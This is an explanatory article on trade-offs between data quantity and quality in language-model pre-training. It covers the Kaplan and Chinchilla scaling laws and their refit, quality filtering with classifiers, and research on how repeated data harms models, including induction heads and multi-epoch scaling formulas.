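# Data Quantity and Data Quality in Language-Model Pre-training

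## What do data quantity and data quality mean, and what is a scaling law?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, from a huge body of web pages, books, papers and code. How well the model turns out depends partly on how much text there is and partly on how good the text is. Developers often have to trade quantity against quality, because much of the text on the web is poor and removing it leaves less to train on.

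The model handles text in units called tokens, usually a word or part of a word. Given the opening "The soup was too hot to", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.5 to "eat", 0.05 to "touch" and almost none to "Tuesday". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers it computes with, to make the token that came next in the training text slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that token is "eat" and 3.0 if it is "touch". The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average. Researchers usually measure loss on held-out text,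 which the model did not see in training.

Training also requires compute, measured in arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. If compute is fixed, a larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

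### What counts as more data

"More data" may mean a larger raw pool, more unique tokens left after cleaning, or more tokens processed during training. Any of these counts could be reported as the size of the dataset, and within a single project they can differ by a factor of a hundred. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, filtered them down to 3.8 trillion, added some code and mathematics, and trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens.

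*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a data pipeline that started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, documents of unusual length, repetitive text and documents not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, reduced this to 9.7 billion. Exact copies alone made up two thirds of the 38.8 billion. Academic PDFs, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion.

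That mix contains 4.5 trillion of the pool's 8.1 trillion web tokens, and 409 billion tokens of code from a source that holds only 137 billion, so the model saw the code about three times on average. The number of tokens seen was therefore lower than the number of unique tokens for web text and higher for code.

The number of tokens counted as unique depends on how thoroughly a corpus has been deduplicated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token web corpus that still contains many near-duplicates because its makers never deduplicated it as a whole. Such a token count overstates how much distinct text there is, by an amount that can't be determined from the count alone.

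### What counts as better data

"Quality" is an even looser term, because people use "low quality" for five different defects. A web page that explains how vaccines work may be duplicated on forty other sites, or cluttered with menus and cookie notices. It may be clean but say almost nothing, or be clean and detailed but wrong. A page with none of these faults may still do little for a model whose developers test it on algebra.

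The senses can pull against each other. The *Olmo 3* developers note, for example, that a high number of copies is a weak sign of a good document, so removing duplicates throws away some information about quality. (They deduplicated anyway and put repetition back later, for the documents that scored best.)

Data quality has no agreed unit. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* paper, which describes an open web corpus, acknowledges that "high quality" is not a well-defined term and that people cannot always recognize it by looking at a document. Li and colleagues found human judgments of limited value for picking out good training text. They instead train models with a fixed recipe on competing datasets and infer the quality of the data from the models' results on 53 tasks.

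The most common automatic substitute is a classifier, a small program that learns to distinguish a trusted reference set from ordinary web text. Developers keep the documents that score highest. The classifier does not check whether a document is true, and its score is not quite a measure of resemblance to the reference set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus. As they kept less of the corpus, accuracy on a school science test generally rose, but loss on the reference set often got worse, sometimes worse than with no filtering.

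Their explanation is that the classifier ranks documents by how likely they are in the reference set divided by how likely they are on the web. A document can therefore score well because it is unlike the web, even if it isn't typical of the reference set. The researchers saw the largest gains on the science test when they used the test's own questions as the reference set. Much of the "quality" measured by such a score may therefore be similarity to the test.

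Nait Saada and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion. They count text as cleaner if a model trained on it predicts even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. Mixtures of clean and dirty documents meet this criterion, but slices chosen by a quality classifier do not.

If good data is defined as whatever gives good results, then "good data gives good results" is empty. The claim becomes testable when researchers use small models to predict which data will work better for large ones, because training the large models can show the prediction to be wrong. Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of curating data using small models and then again using models with 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84 when the small models had 400 million parameters and 0.98 when they had 3 billion.

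### From larger models to more text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute. An influential early one came from Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in each quantity, which means that each doubling of the quantity multiplies the loss by the same factor, provided nothing else limits the model. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and doubling the data by about 0.94.

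From these fits, they concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers likewise favored larger models over more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned the advice. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. They followed models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, varied model size at fixed compute to find the lowest loss, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods gave nearly the same answer,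 that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues think the earlier work missed this mainly because of how it set the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how many tokens it was trained on. A model stopped partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule matches the length of its run, so short runs on little data did worse than they could have. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

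Researchers tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used about as much compute as Gopher's, but the model was a quarter of the size. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which splits a fixed compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss.

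A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as many tokens under the Kaplan rule and ten times as many under the Chinchilla rule, so developers who follow the Chinchilla rule have to find much more text.

### The formula, worked through

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size. B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

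For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which bring the predicted loss to 1.94. Doubling the tokens to 2.8 trillion multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, and lowers the predicted loss by 0.029.

That small drop is about 12 percent of the loss that training could still remove, since the floor accounts for 1.69 of the 1.94. The same constants predict a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and the predicted gap of 0.06 between the two models corresponded to a difference of nearly eight points on MMLU.

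The constants themselves need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor (1.82) and a data term that shrinks faster with more tokens (β = 0.37). The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. Rounding did damage too: writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. For Chinchilla's size and data, the two sets of constants give the following, in nats per token:

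| | Published constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Gain from doubling the tokens | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Gain from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The two fits predict nearly the same losses, but the value of more text is two fifths lower in the refit. The refit is also more coherent. At the best split of a fixed budget, a small percentage increase in parameters should improve the loss as much as an equal percentage increase in tokens, and in the right-hand column, doubling parameters and doubling tokens help almost equally. The published constants imply that Chinchilla was still short of data and that the best ratio at its scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the model that the same team built. The refit puts the best ratio at about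 20.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as compute grows only because α and β are close to each other. For that ratio to be 20 when both exponents are near 0.35, B has to be about 2.85 times A, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). The best ratio also varies with the training text and the model's design. A LessWrong comment, *on ai scaling*, puts it at 37 for Meta's Llama 3 405B, and several times higher for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

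Another weakness of the formula is that it adds the size term to the data term, so it predicts that doubling the tokens will help a tiny model as much as an enormous one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this prediction on 538 configurations across two grids of training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text. The Chinchilla form was accurate in the middle of the grids but was off by several percent at the corners, where a model had far too little text for its size or far more than usual. In one grid, adding a single exponent that ties size and data together cut the error on the largest runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions also worsen as the target run gets larger relative to the runs used to fit it. Errors of a few percent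 matter when doubling the data lowers the loss by only one or two percent. The formula is therefore useful for reasoning about trade-offs, but it does not reliably forecast the exact loss of a very large run.

### Putting quality on the same scale

D in the formula counts every token equally, whether it comes from spam or a textbook. Few people believe the two are equally useful, and *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) argues for adding a quality term on these grounds. A simpler fix is to treat quality as a multiplier. If each token of a good corpus is as useful as m tokens of an ordinary one, then mD replaces D. This product is the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens from a reference corpus that would give the same loss.

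With m = 2, a model of Chinchilla's size could reach Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 on 0.7 trillion tokens of the better text, or 1.91 on the full 1.4 trillion. A gain in quality can therefore be expressed as an equivalent increase in data or, less certainly, in model size. By the published constants, matching that 0.029 reduction in loss with a bigger model would take about 3.5 times the parameters. By the refit, doubling the data reduces the loss by less, and a little under twice the parameters would match it.

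The same device accounts for repeated data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) proposed a law in which repeated tokens are worth less than new ones. The law assumes that each further exposure to a token is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) summarizes it. A corpus read several times therefore counts as more data than its unique tokens but less than the total number of tokens seen in training.

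The comparison makes sense only if both models are tested on the same held-out text. The floor E depends on the text, not the model, and some text is easier to predict. A model trained on product listings will have a low loss on product listings.

However good the text, a multiplier on D cannot lower the loss by more than the whole data term, which for Chinchilla is 0.163 nats by the published constants and 0.075 by the refit. The multiplier may also change as D grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing a model on a different kind of text from its training text added a roughly constant amount to the loss. Making up a constant amount takes more and more tokens as the data term shrinks, so no fixed number of tokens offsets such a mismatch.

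Data quality can also change how a developer should divide the compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data.

### Which runs out first, compute or text

A training run is compute-limited when there is more suitable text than the compute budget can process, and data-limited when the budget could process more unique text than exists. Chinchilla was compute-limited, and all the runs behind its scaling law used less than one epoch (one full pass through the training data).

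In the compute-limited case, discarding text loses little because the model would never have reached most of it. One standard setting in *DataComp-LM* pairs a raw pool of 7.85 trillion tokens with a training run of 138 billion, so a filter can remove 98 percent of the pool and still leave enough for the run without repetition. In the data-limited case, a developer who discards documents must repeat what remains, train for less time or find a substitute.

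Developers have been moving towards the data-limited case by overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number. This is reasonable because Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that compute to the calculation. In one of its examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17 percent of the total compute.

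The same team trained 47 models to test whether small models stop improving with more training data, and found that they did not. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters.

Developers now train language models on far more tokens per parameter than they used to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-3 and Gopher as undertrained, with one or two tokens per parameter. A table from the research group Epoch AI, *training tokens per parameter*, lists 214 for Llama 3 70B and, for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, 484 for each parameter in use at any one time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio for models with downloadable weights grew by a factor of 3.1 each year from 2022 to 2025, and by August 2025 recent models had about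 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Llama 3 70B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, illustrates the effect on the demand for text. With the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, Meta would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on about 4.6 trillion tokens. The filtered web corpus of *DataComp-LM*, at 3.8 trillion tokens, would have covered most of that, but it covers only a quarter of the 15 trillion Meta used.

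## Why can repeating a small part of the data do so much harm?

A developer whose corpus is smaller than the planned training run can repeat some of the text. Repeating the whole corpus a few times proved fairly harmless, but repeating a small part of it a hundred times can do more damage than leaving that part out. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this damage and tried to explain it in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022).

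Some repetition is deliberate. Developers often want a source they trust, such as Wikipedia or books, to fill a larger share of training than its size allows, so the model reads it several times. The *Olmo 3* developers did this with code. Other repetition is accidental, because deduplication misses copies. For example, software that compares wording won't detect that one page is a translation of another. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that such missed copies matter more for stronger models. They measured the correction that each document makes to a model's parameters. In weak models, the corrections from a text and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated texts, but they were more alike in stronger models, so the pair acts increasingly like two copies of one document as models improve.

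### The experiment

Every language model in the 2022 study trained on 100 billion tokens from a collection of 400 billion. A little over half of the collection was filtered Common Crawl pages, and about a third was books. Most of each model's training text appeared once. The rest was a small random subset of the same collection, repeated many times.

If repeated text makes up 10 percent of training, it fills 10 billion tokens, which could be 1 billion tokens seen 10 times, 100 million seen 100 times or 10 million seen 1,000 times. The researchers varied the number of repetitions, the repeated share (from 1 to 90 percent) and the size of the model (over three orders of magnitude, up to about a billion parameters). They tested the models on held-out text.

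They report the damage as a loss of effective size. If a model with 800 million parameters predicts held-out text only as well as a 400-million-parameter model trained without repeated text, its effective size has halved.

### The harmful middle

Repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like a smaller one. The repeated text took up 10 percent of training, and the other 90 percent was unique. The paper's abstract puts the model's effective size at 400 million parameters, and its main text puts it close to 340 million.

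Dropping the repeated text would have cost far less. By the published Chinchilla constants, the loss of an 800-million-parameter model rises by about 0.01 nats if it trains on 90 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and by 0.10 nats if it has half the parameters. The same constants put the effective data of the damaged run at about 40 billion tokens. On that reckoning, 10 billion repeated tokens wiped out the benefit of some 50 billion fresh ones. (The constants come from different text and different models, so these figures are only a guide.)

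When repeated text made up 10 percent of the training data, it did the most harm at an intermediate number of repetitions. Text repeated only a few times or very many times did little harm.

Hernandez and colleagues connect this peak to double descent, a pattern in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. In its best-known form, described in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), this happens as the number of parameters increases. The error rises when the model begins to overfit, fitting accidents of its training examples at the expense of new data. The pattern can also appear during a single training run. When 90 percent of the training text was repeated, with between 100 and 10,000 repeats, held-out loss fell, rose in the middle of the run and fell again. With 50 percent repeated, loss plateaued for a long time instead of rising.

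The harm occurred when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning the model had nearly memorized it. A developer can watch for this during training.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in other language-model scaling studies, such as those of Kaplan and Hoffmann, perhaps because stopping training early can remove it. Hernandez and colleagues did not explore early stopping or other standard ways to limit overfitting, so some of the damage they measured may be avoidable.

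Experiments on small models can fail to reveal the problem. With text repeated 122 times, models of up to about 100 million parameters stayed almost exactly on the normal scaling law, but larger ones fell well short of it. A developer extrapolating from the small models would have expected no trouble. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew all the training text from a limited pool: small models scaled normally, while larger ones fell increasingly short of the scaling law.

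### Why memorising can lower the training loss

Training reduces the average loss over everything the model reads, including the repeated text. Memorising that text can therefore reduce the average even if the model gets worse at everything else. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a 400-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.2, and fully memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose that 10 percent of the tokens are repeats and that memorising them costs the model half its effective size. Its average training loss is then

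0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly below the 2.0 it would have without memorising. On held-out text, where the memorised passages are no help, the loss is 2.2.

The assumed penalty is probably too high, so the margin is probably less thin than it looks. Under both the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas, halving the size of such a model raises its loss by about 0.1 nats. Using that figure would lower the average to about 1.89.

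The same arithmetic also limits the damage. With 3 percent of tokens repeated, memorising them lowers the average loss only if the loss on the remaining text stays below 2.0/0.97, or 2.06. By the paper's round numbers, a model about 1.24 times smaller would have that loss. The largest increase in held-out loss that the researchers measured at 3 percent was equivalent to using a model 1.15 times smaller.

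None of this explains why the number of repeats matters so much, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity. A large amount of text repeated a few times is too much to fit, and the model doesn't see it often enough to memorise it. A tiny amount repeated thousands of times is easy to memorise but uses little of the model's capacity. Between these extremes, the text is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses capacity the model needs for other learning.

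They offer this as a hypothesis, and a later estimate of capacity fits it only partly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 800 million parameters can hold about 2.9 billion bits. Storing 100 million tokens at 2 nats (2.9 bits) each would take 0.29 billion bits, a tenth of that capacity. That is a large share for 0.1 percent of the data, but much less than half. Models may store real text less efficiently than random strings, or lack of space may not be the main cause.

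Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found a similar peak in linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their model is given only some of the inputs that determine the answer, so it fits some chance patterns in its examples as if they were real. These patterns tend to cancel out across different examples, but every copy of an example contains the same one. The variance they cause therefore grows as r² with r copies of one example, but only as r with r different examples.

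In linear regression, the fit is worst when the repeated examples are fairly numerous and each one counts heavily. A handful of examples can distort only a handful of the fitted weights, however often they are repeated, while each of a great many examples repeated a few times has little influence. Since linear regression involves no language or neural network, this peak in harm may be a general result of learning from unevenly repeated data.

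### Copying suffers most

The overall loss does not show where a language model gets worse. To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. A model can do well on this test without knowing the book, because after the first copy it only has to repeat the earlier text. When 3 percent of the training text was repeated at the most harmful frequency, the models copied as badly as models up to 3 times smaller, though their held-out loss was only as bad as that of models at most 1.15 times smaller.

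The failure is easier to see in individual words. At each of the last three mentions of "Potters" in the passage, a one-layer model trained without repeated data gave "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot". A one-layer model trained with 10 percent repeated data gave it less than 4 percent.

Copying of this kind probably depends on induction heads. An attention head is a component of the model that moves information from selected earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two such heads. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and makes the same token more probable now. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This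 works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so a model that uses the circuit is doing more than recalling stored text.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a passage. They showed this in small models by removing the heads, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) strengthened the case for widely used large models. In its experiments, removing the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the strongest matching behavior showed that these heads were essential for learning from examples in the prompt.

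Hernandez and colleagues measured the same matching behavior in their own models. With 3 percent repeated data, the score was typical of a model 1.47 times smaller on average, though another passage in the paper gives the factor as 2. By either figure, repetition damaged induction heads more than it worsened the overall loss. This difference disappeared at the highest shares of repeated data, even though repetition still harmed copying disproportionately.

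It is less clear whether memorisation displaces induction heads. In one two-layer model, a simpler kind of head seemed to have replaced the induction head. But tracing each head's contribution to the predictions did not show whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

Repetition can even help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and found that repetition speeds up the appearance of the narrowly focused attention that these heads rely on. The advantage was temporary, and more realistic models later overfit.

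Some of the harm lasts into later training. Hernandez and colleagues took an 800-million-parameter model pre-trained on heavily repeated data and fine-tuned it on Python code. The model soon forgot the repeated text and recovered most of its lost performance. Even so, it ended up performing like a model 1.6 times smaller trained on Python from scratch, so it would have done better with no pre-training at all. This effect required extreme repetition. The paper describes the starting model in one place as having 50 percent repeated data and a tenfold loss of effective size, and in another as having 90 percent and a 73-fold loss.

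### How many repeats are too many

The harmful number of repeats depends on the size of the model. For each size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated the fewest and the most repeats that caused at least half of the maximum damage. They then fitted a power law to each boundary:

E = k × N^a

where E is the number of repeats and N the number of parameters. The lower boundary has k = 4.2 × 10⁶ and a = −0.56. The upper boundary has k = 5.1 × 10⁷ and a = −0.50. For 800 million parameters, N^0.56 is about 97,000 and N^0.50 about 28,000, so the harmful range runs from 43 to 1,800 repeats. The table gives the range for other sizes, along with the amount of text involved if repeats fill 10 billion of the 100 billion training tokens.

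| Parameters | Harmful number of repeats | Unique tokens in the repeated subset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 140 to 5,100 | 72 million down to 2 million |
| 800 million | 43 to 1,800 | 230 million down to 6 million |
| 10 billion | 11 to 510 | 950 million down to 20 million |
| 175 billion | 2 to 120 | 4.7 billion down to 80 million |

The last row is an uncertain extrapolation. It implies that training on the same text only twice would substantially harm a model the size of GPT-3, but that model is more than a hundred times larger than the largest models in the experiment, which had about a billion parameters. The fits are also noisy, and a clean trend appeared only when the researchers combined runs with different shares of repeated data. For example, at 1,220 repeats, a model with a billion parameters had recovered to an effective size of 0.8 times its actual size, although the formula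 still places it inside the harmful range.

Hernandez and colleagues list the fixed number of training tokens as their first limitation. A budget of 100 billion tokens is 125 per parameter for an 800-million-parameter model, but only 0.6 per parameter for one with 175 billion. Developers train large models on many more tokens than that. Since loss starts falling again after the peak, the researchers expect the damage in a real run to be milder than their extrapolation.

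Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time scaling training length with model size. They trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters on between a quarter and four times the Chinchilla number of tokens, keeping the repeated share at 10 percent. The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. Both values fall within the ranges the 2022 formula gives for those sizes (250 to 8,700 and 70 to 2,750). Longer or shorter training barely changed the most harmful number of repeats, so the original experiment's fixed token budget may not have distorted it much, at least for small models.

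The new fit is steeper, however, with the most harmful number of repeats falling as N^−0.96, almost in inverse proportion to model size. Above about 60 billion parameters, the formula puts that number below one, which is impossible, so Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it to make exact predictions for very large models. Developers can't use either formula to work out how many times they can safely repeat a document when training a frontier model.

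In the newer experiment, the worst repeat counts raised held-out loss by only 1 to 4 percent. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, without repetition, the largest model could have reached the same loss with 67 percent of the compute, and the smallest with 81 percent. These percentages are approximate because they are based on only six runs without repetition, but the share of compute wasted grew with model size.

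### Repeating text that is better than the rest

Hernandez and colleagues picked the repeated subset at random, so it was no better than the text around it. Their study therefore tests uneven repetition and can't show how much good text helps. It does show that token counts are an incomplete measure of quantity. If a model processes 100 billion tokens in total and sees 1 billion tokens 10 times each, the run has 91 billion unique tokens. If it instead sees 100 million tokens 100 times each, the run has 90.1 billion. The counts are almost the same, yet the second run can halve the effective size of an 800-million-parameter model.

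A developer who repeats Wikipedia expects its quality to outweigh the harm from repetition. Hernandez and colleagues thought their results could plausibly apply to this case, and they warned developers of large models about overfitting on Wikipedia and books. Later experiments suggest that moderate repetition of a valuable source can be worthwhile. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs at Apple that mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with fresh general text. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

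This is compatible with the 2022 results. Sedova and colleagues trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters, and the harmful range for models of that size starts at 43 or more repeats. They also measured loss on new text from the scarce source, where extra exposure should help most, while Hernandez and colleagues measured it on the general mix. Repetition has worked less well in at least one practical case. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, saw an early plateau when they repeated mathematics data about ten times.

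A good source of fixed size should also make up a smaller share of the data in a longer training run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated good or better. The best share for Wikipedia fell as training lengthened, because the same share of a longer run meant more repeats. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share estimated from a trial run at a sixteenth of the full length was off by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the Wikipedia set in proportion to the trial run, which kept the number of repeats the same, reduced the error to 10 points.

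When the best text is very scarce, slightly worse text can be the better choice. Sedova and colleagues used a quality classifier to rank a web corpus, then compared the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent. They mixed each with ordinary text from the same corpus and measured loss on the examples of good text that had defined the classifier. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1 percent and 2.33 with the top 10 percent, which the model did not have to repeat as often.

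## How often can a whole corpus be repeated?

A strict filter leaves a developer with less text, so a training run of the same length has to repeat that text more often. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 70B would take four passes over the filtered web corpus of *DataComp-LM*, or eight if a stricter filter kept only half of it. If a model learns almost as much from a repeated token as from a new one, a small gain in quality is enough to justify the stricter filter, but if it learns much less from repeats, the gain has to be large enough to make up for the lost text.

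### The four-epoch result

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They always repeated the whole corpus and shuffled it after each pass. When they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens, four epochs over 44 billion unique tokens gave a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one epoch over 178 billion unique tokens. In a second set of runs, with models half that size, scores on 19 language tasks also did not drop significantly up to about four epochs.

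Four epochs therefore became a common rule of thumb for how much repetition is harmless. The harm looks larger when expressed as an equivalent reduction in fresh data. With the 2023 paper's constants, such a model has a loss of about 2.19 nats, so a 0.5 percent increase is 0.011 nats. Cutting the fresh tokens from 178 billion to about 150 billion would raise the loss by the same amount. By this estimate, three more passes over 44 billion tokens lowered the loss as much as roughly 100 billion new tokens would have, although the model had to process 134 billion tokens in those passes.

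To predict the effect of other numbers of passes, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the fixed fraction of its value that a token keeps from one exposure to the next, and got about 94 percent. Adding up the exposures gives, to a close approximation, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, 15.4. When R is small, D′ is almost the number of tokens seen. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of 16.4 times U. For a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

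| Epochs | Tokens seen | Effective data | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion | 0 |

If the developer of the 400-billion-token run discards half the corpus and trains on the rest eight times, the effective data falls from 373 to 331 billion tokens. The remaining text only has to be 13 percent more useful per token to make up the difference. If the developer keeps a tenth and trains on it 40 times, that tenth has to be about 2.5 times as useful per token.

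The law treats excess parameters in the same way. Once a model exceeds the compute-optimal size for its unique text, each added parameter helps less than the last. The fitted constant is lower for parameters (5.3) than for passes, so parameters lose their value faster. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that a developer short of text should increase epochs slightly faster than model size as compute grows. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule calls for, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the size the rule calls for.

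### When another pass makes the model worse

In this formula, an extra pass can be useless but never harmful, whereas real models can get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through some of their own runs, including one of 44 epochs, and left such runs out of the fit where they could identify them. They expected better training methods to prevent the rise. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise for both ordinary pre-training text and text from a specialised domain. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and the repeated run ended with the higher loss in about a quarter of the comparisons. An effective-data formula cannot fit such a run, because it never counts a repeated corpus as less than its unique tokens.

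Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separate the benefit of repetition from the harm. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Their law counts every repeated token as fully useful and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

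D is the total number of tokens seen, including repeats, and the first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. In the fit, δ is 1.68, κ is 1.35 and γ is 0.64. Doubling the number of repeats therefore multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. Halving the corpus at the same number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 1.8.

For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give these values in nats per token:

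| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The first few repeats lower the loss a great deal and add almost no penalty. By the sixteenth epoch, the penalty for repetition is larger than the data term, and the model is worse than it was after four. The best number of epochs is about eight, or three or four for a model with a billion parameters trained on the same text.

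The penalty law explains 99 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs in this study, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula. The penalty law also fits the published 2023 runs better (96 percent compared with 87), although Lovelace and colleagues did not use those runs to devise it.

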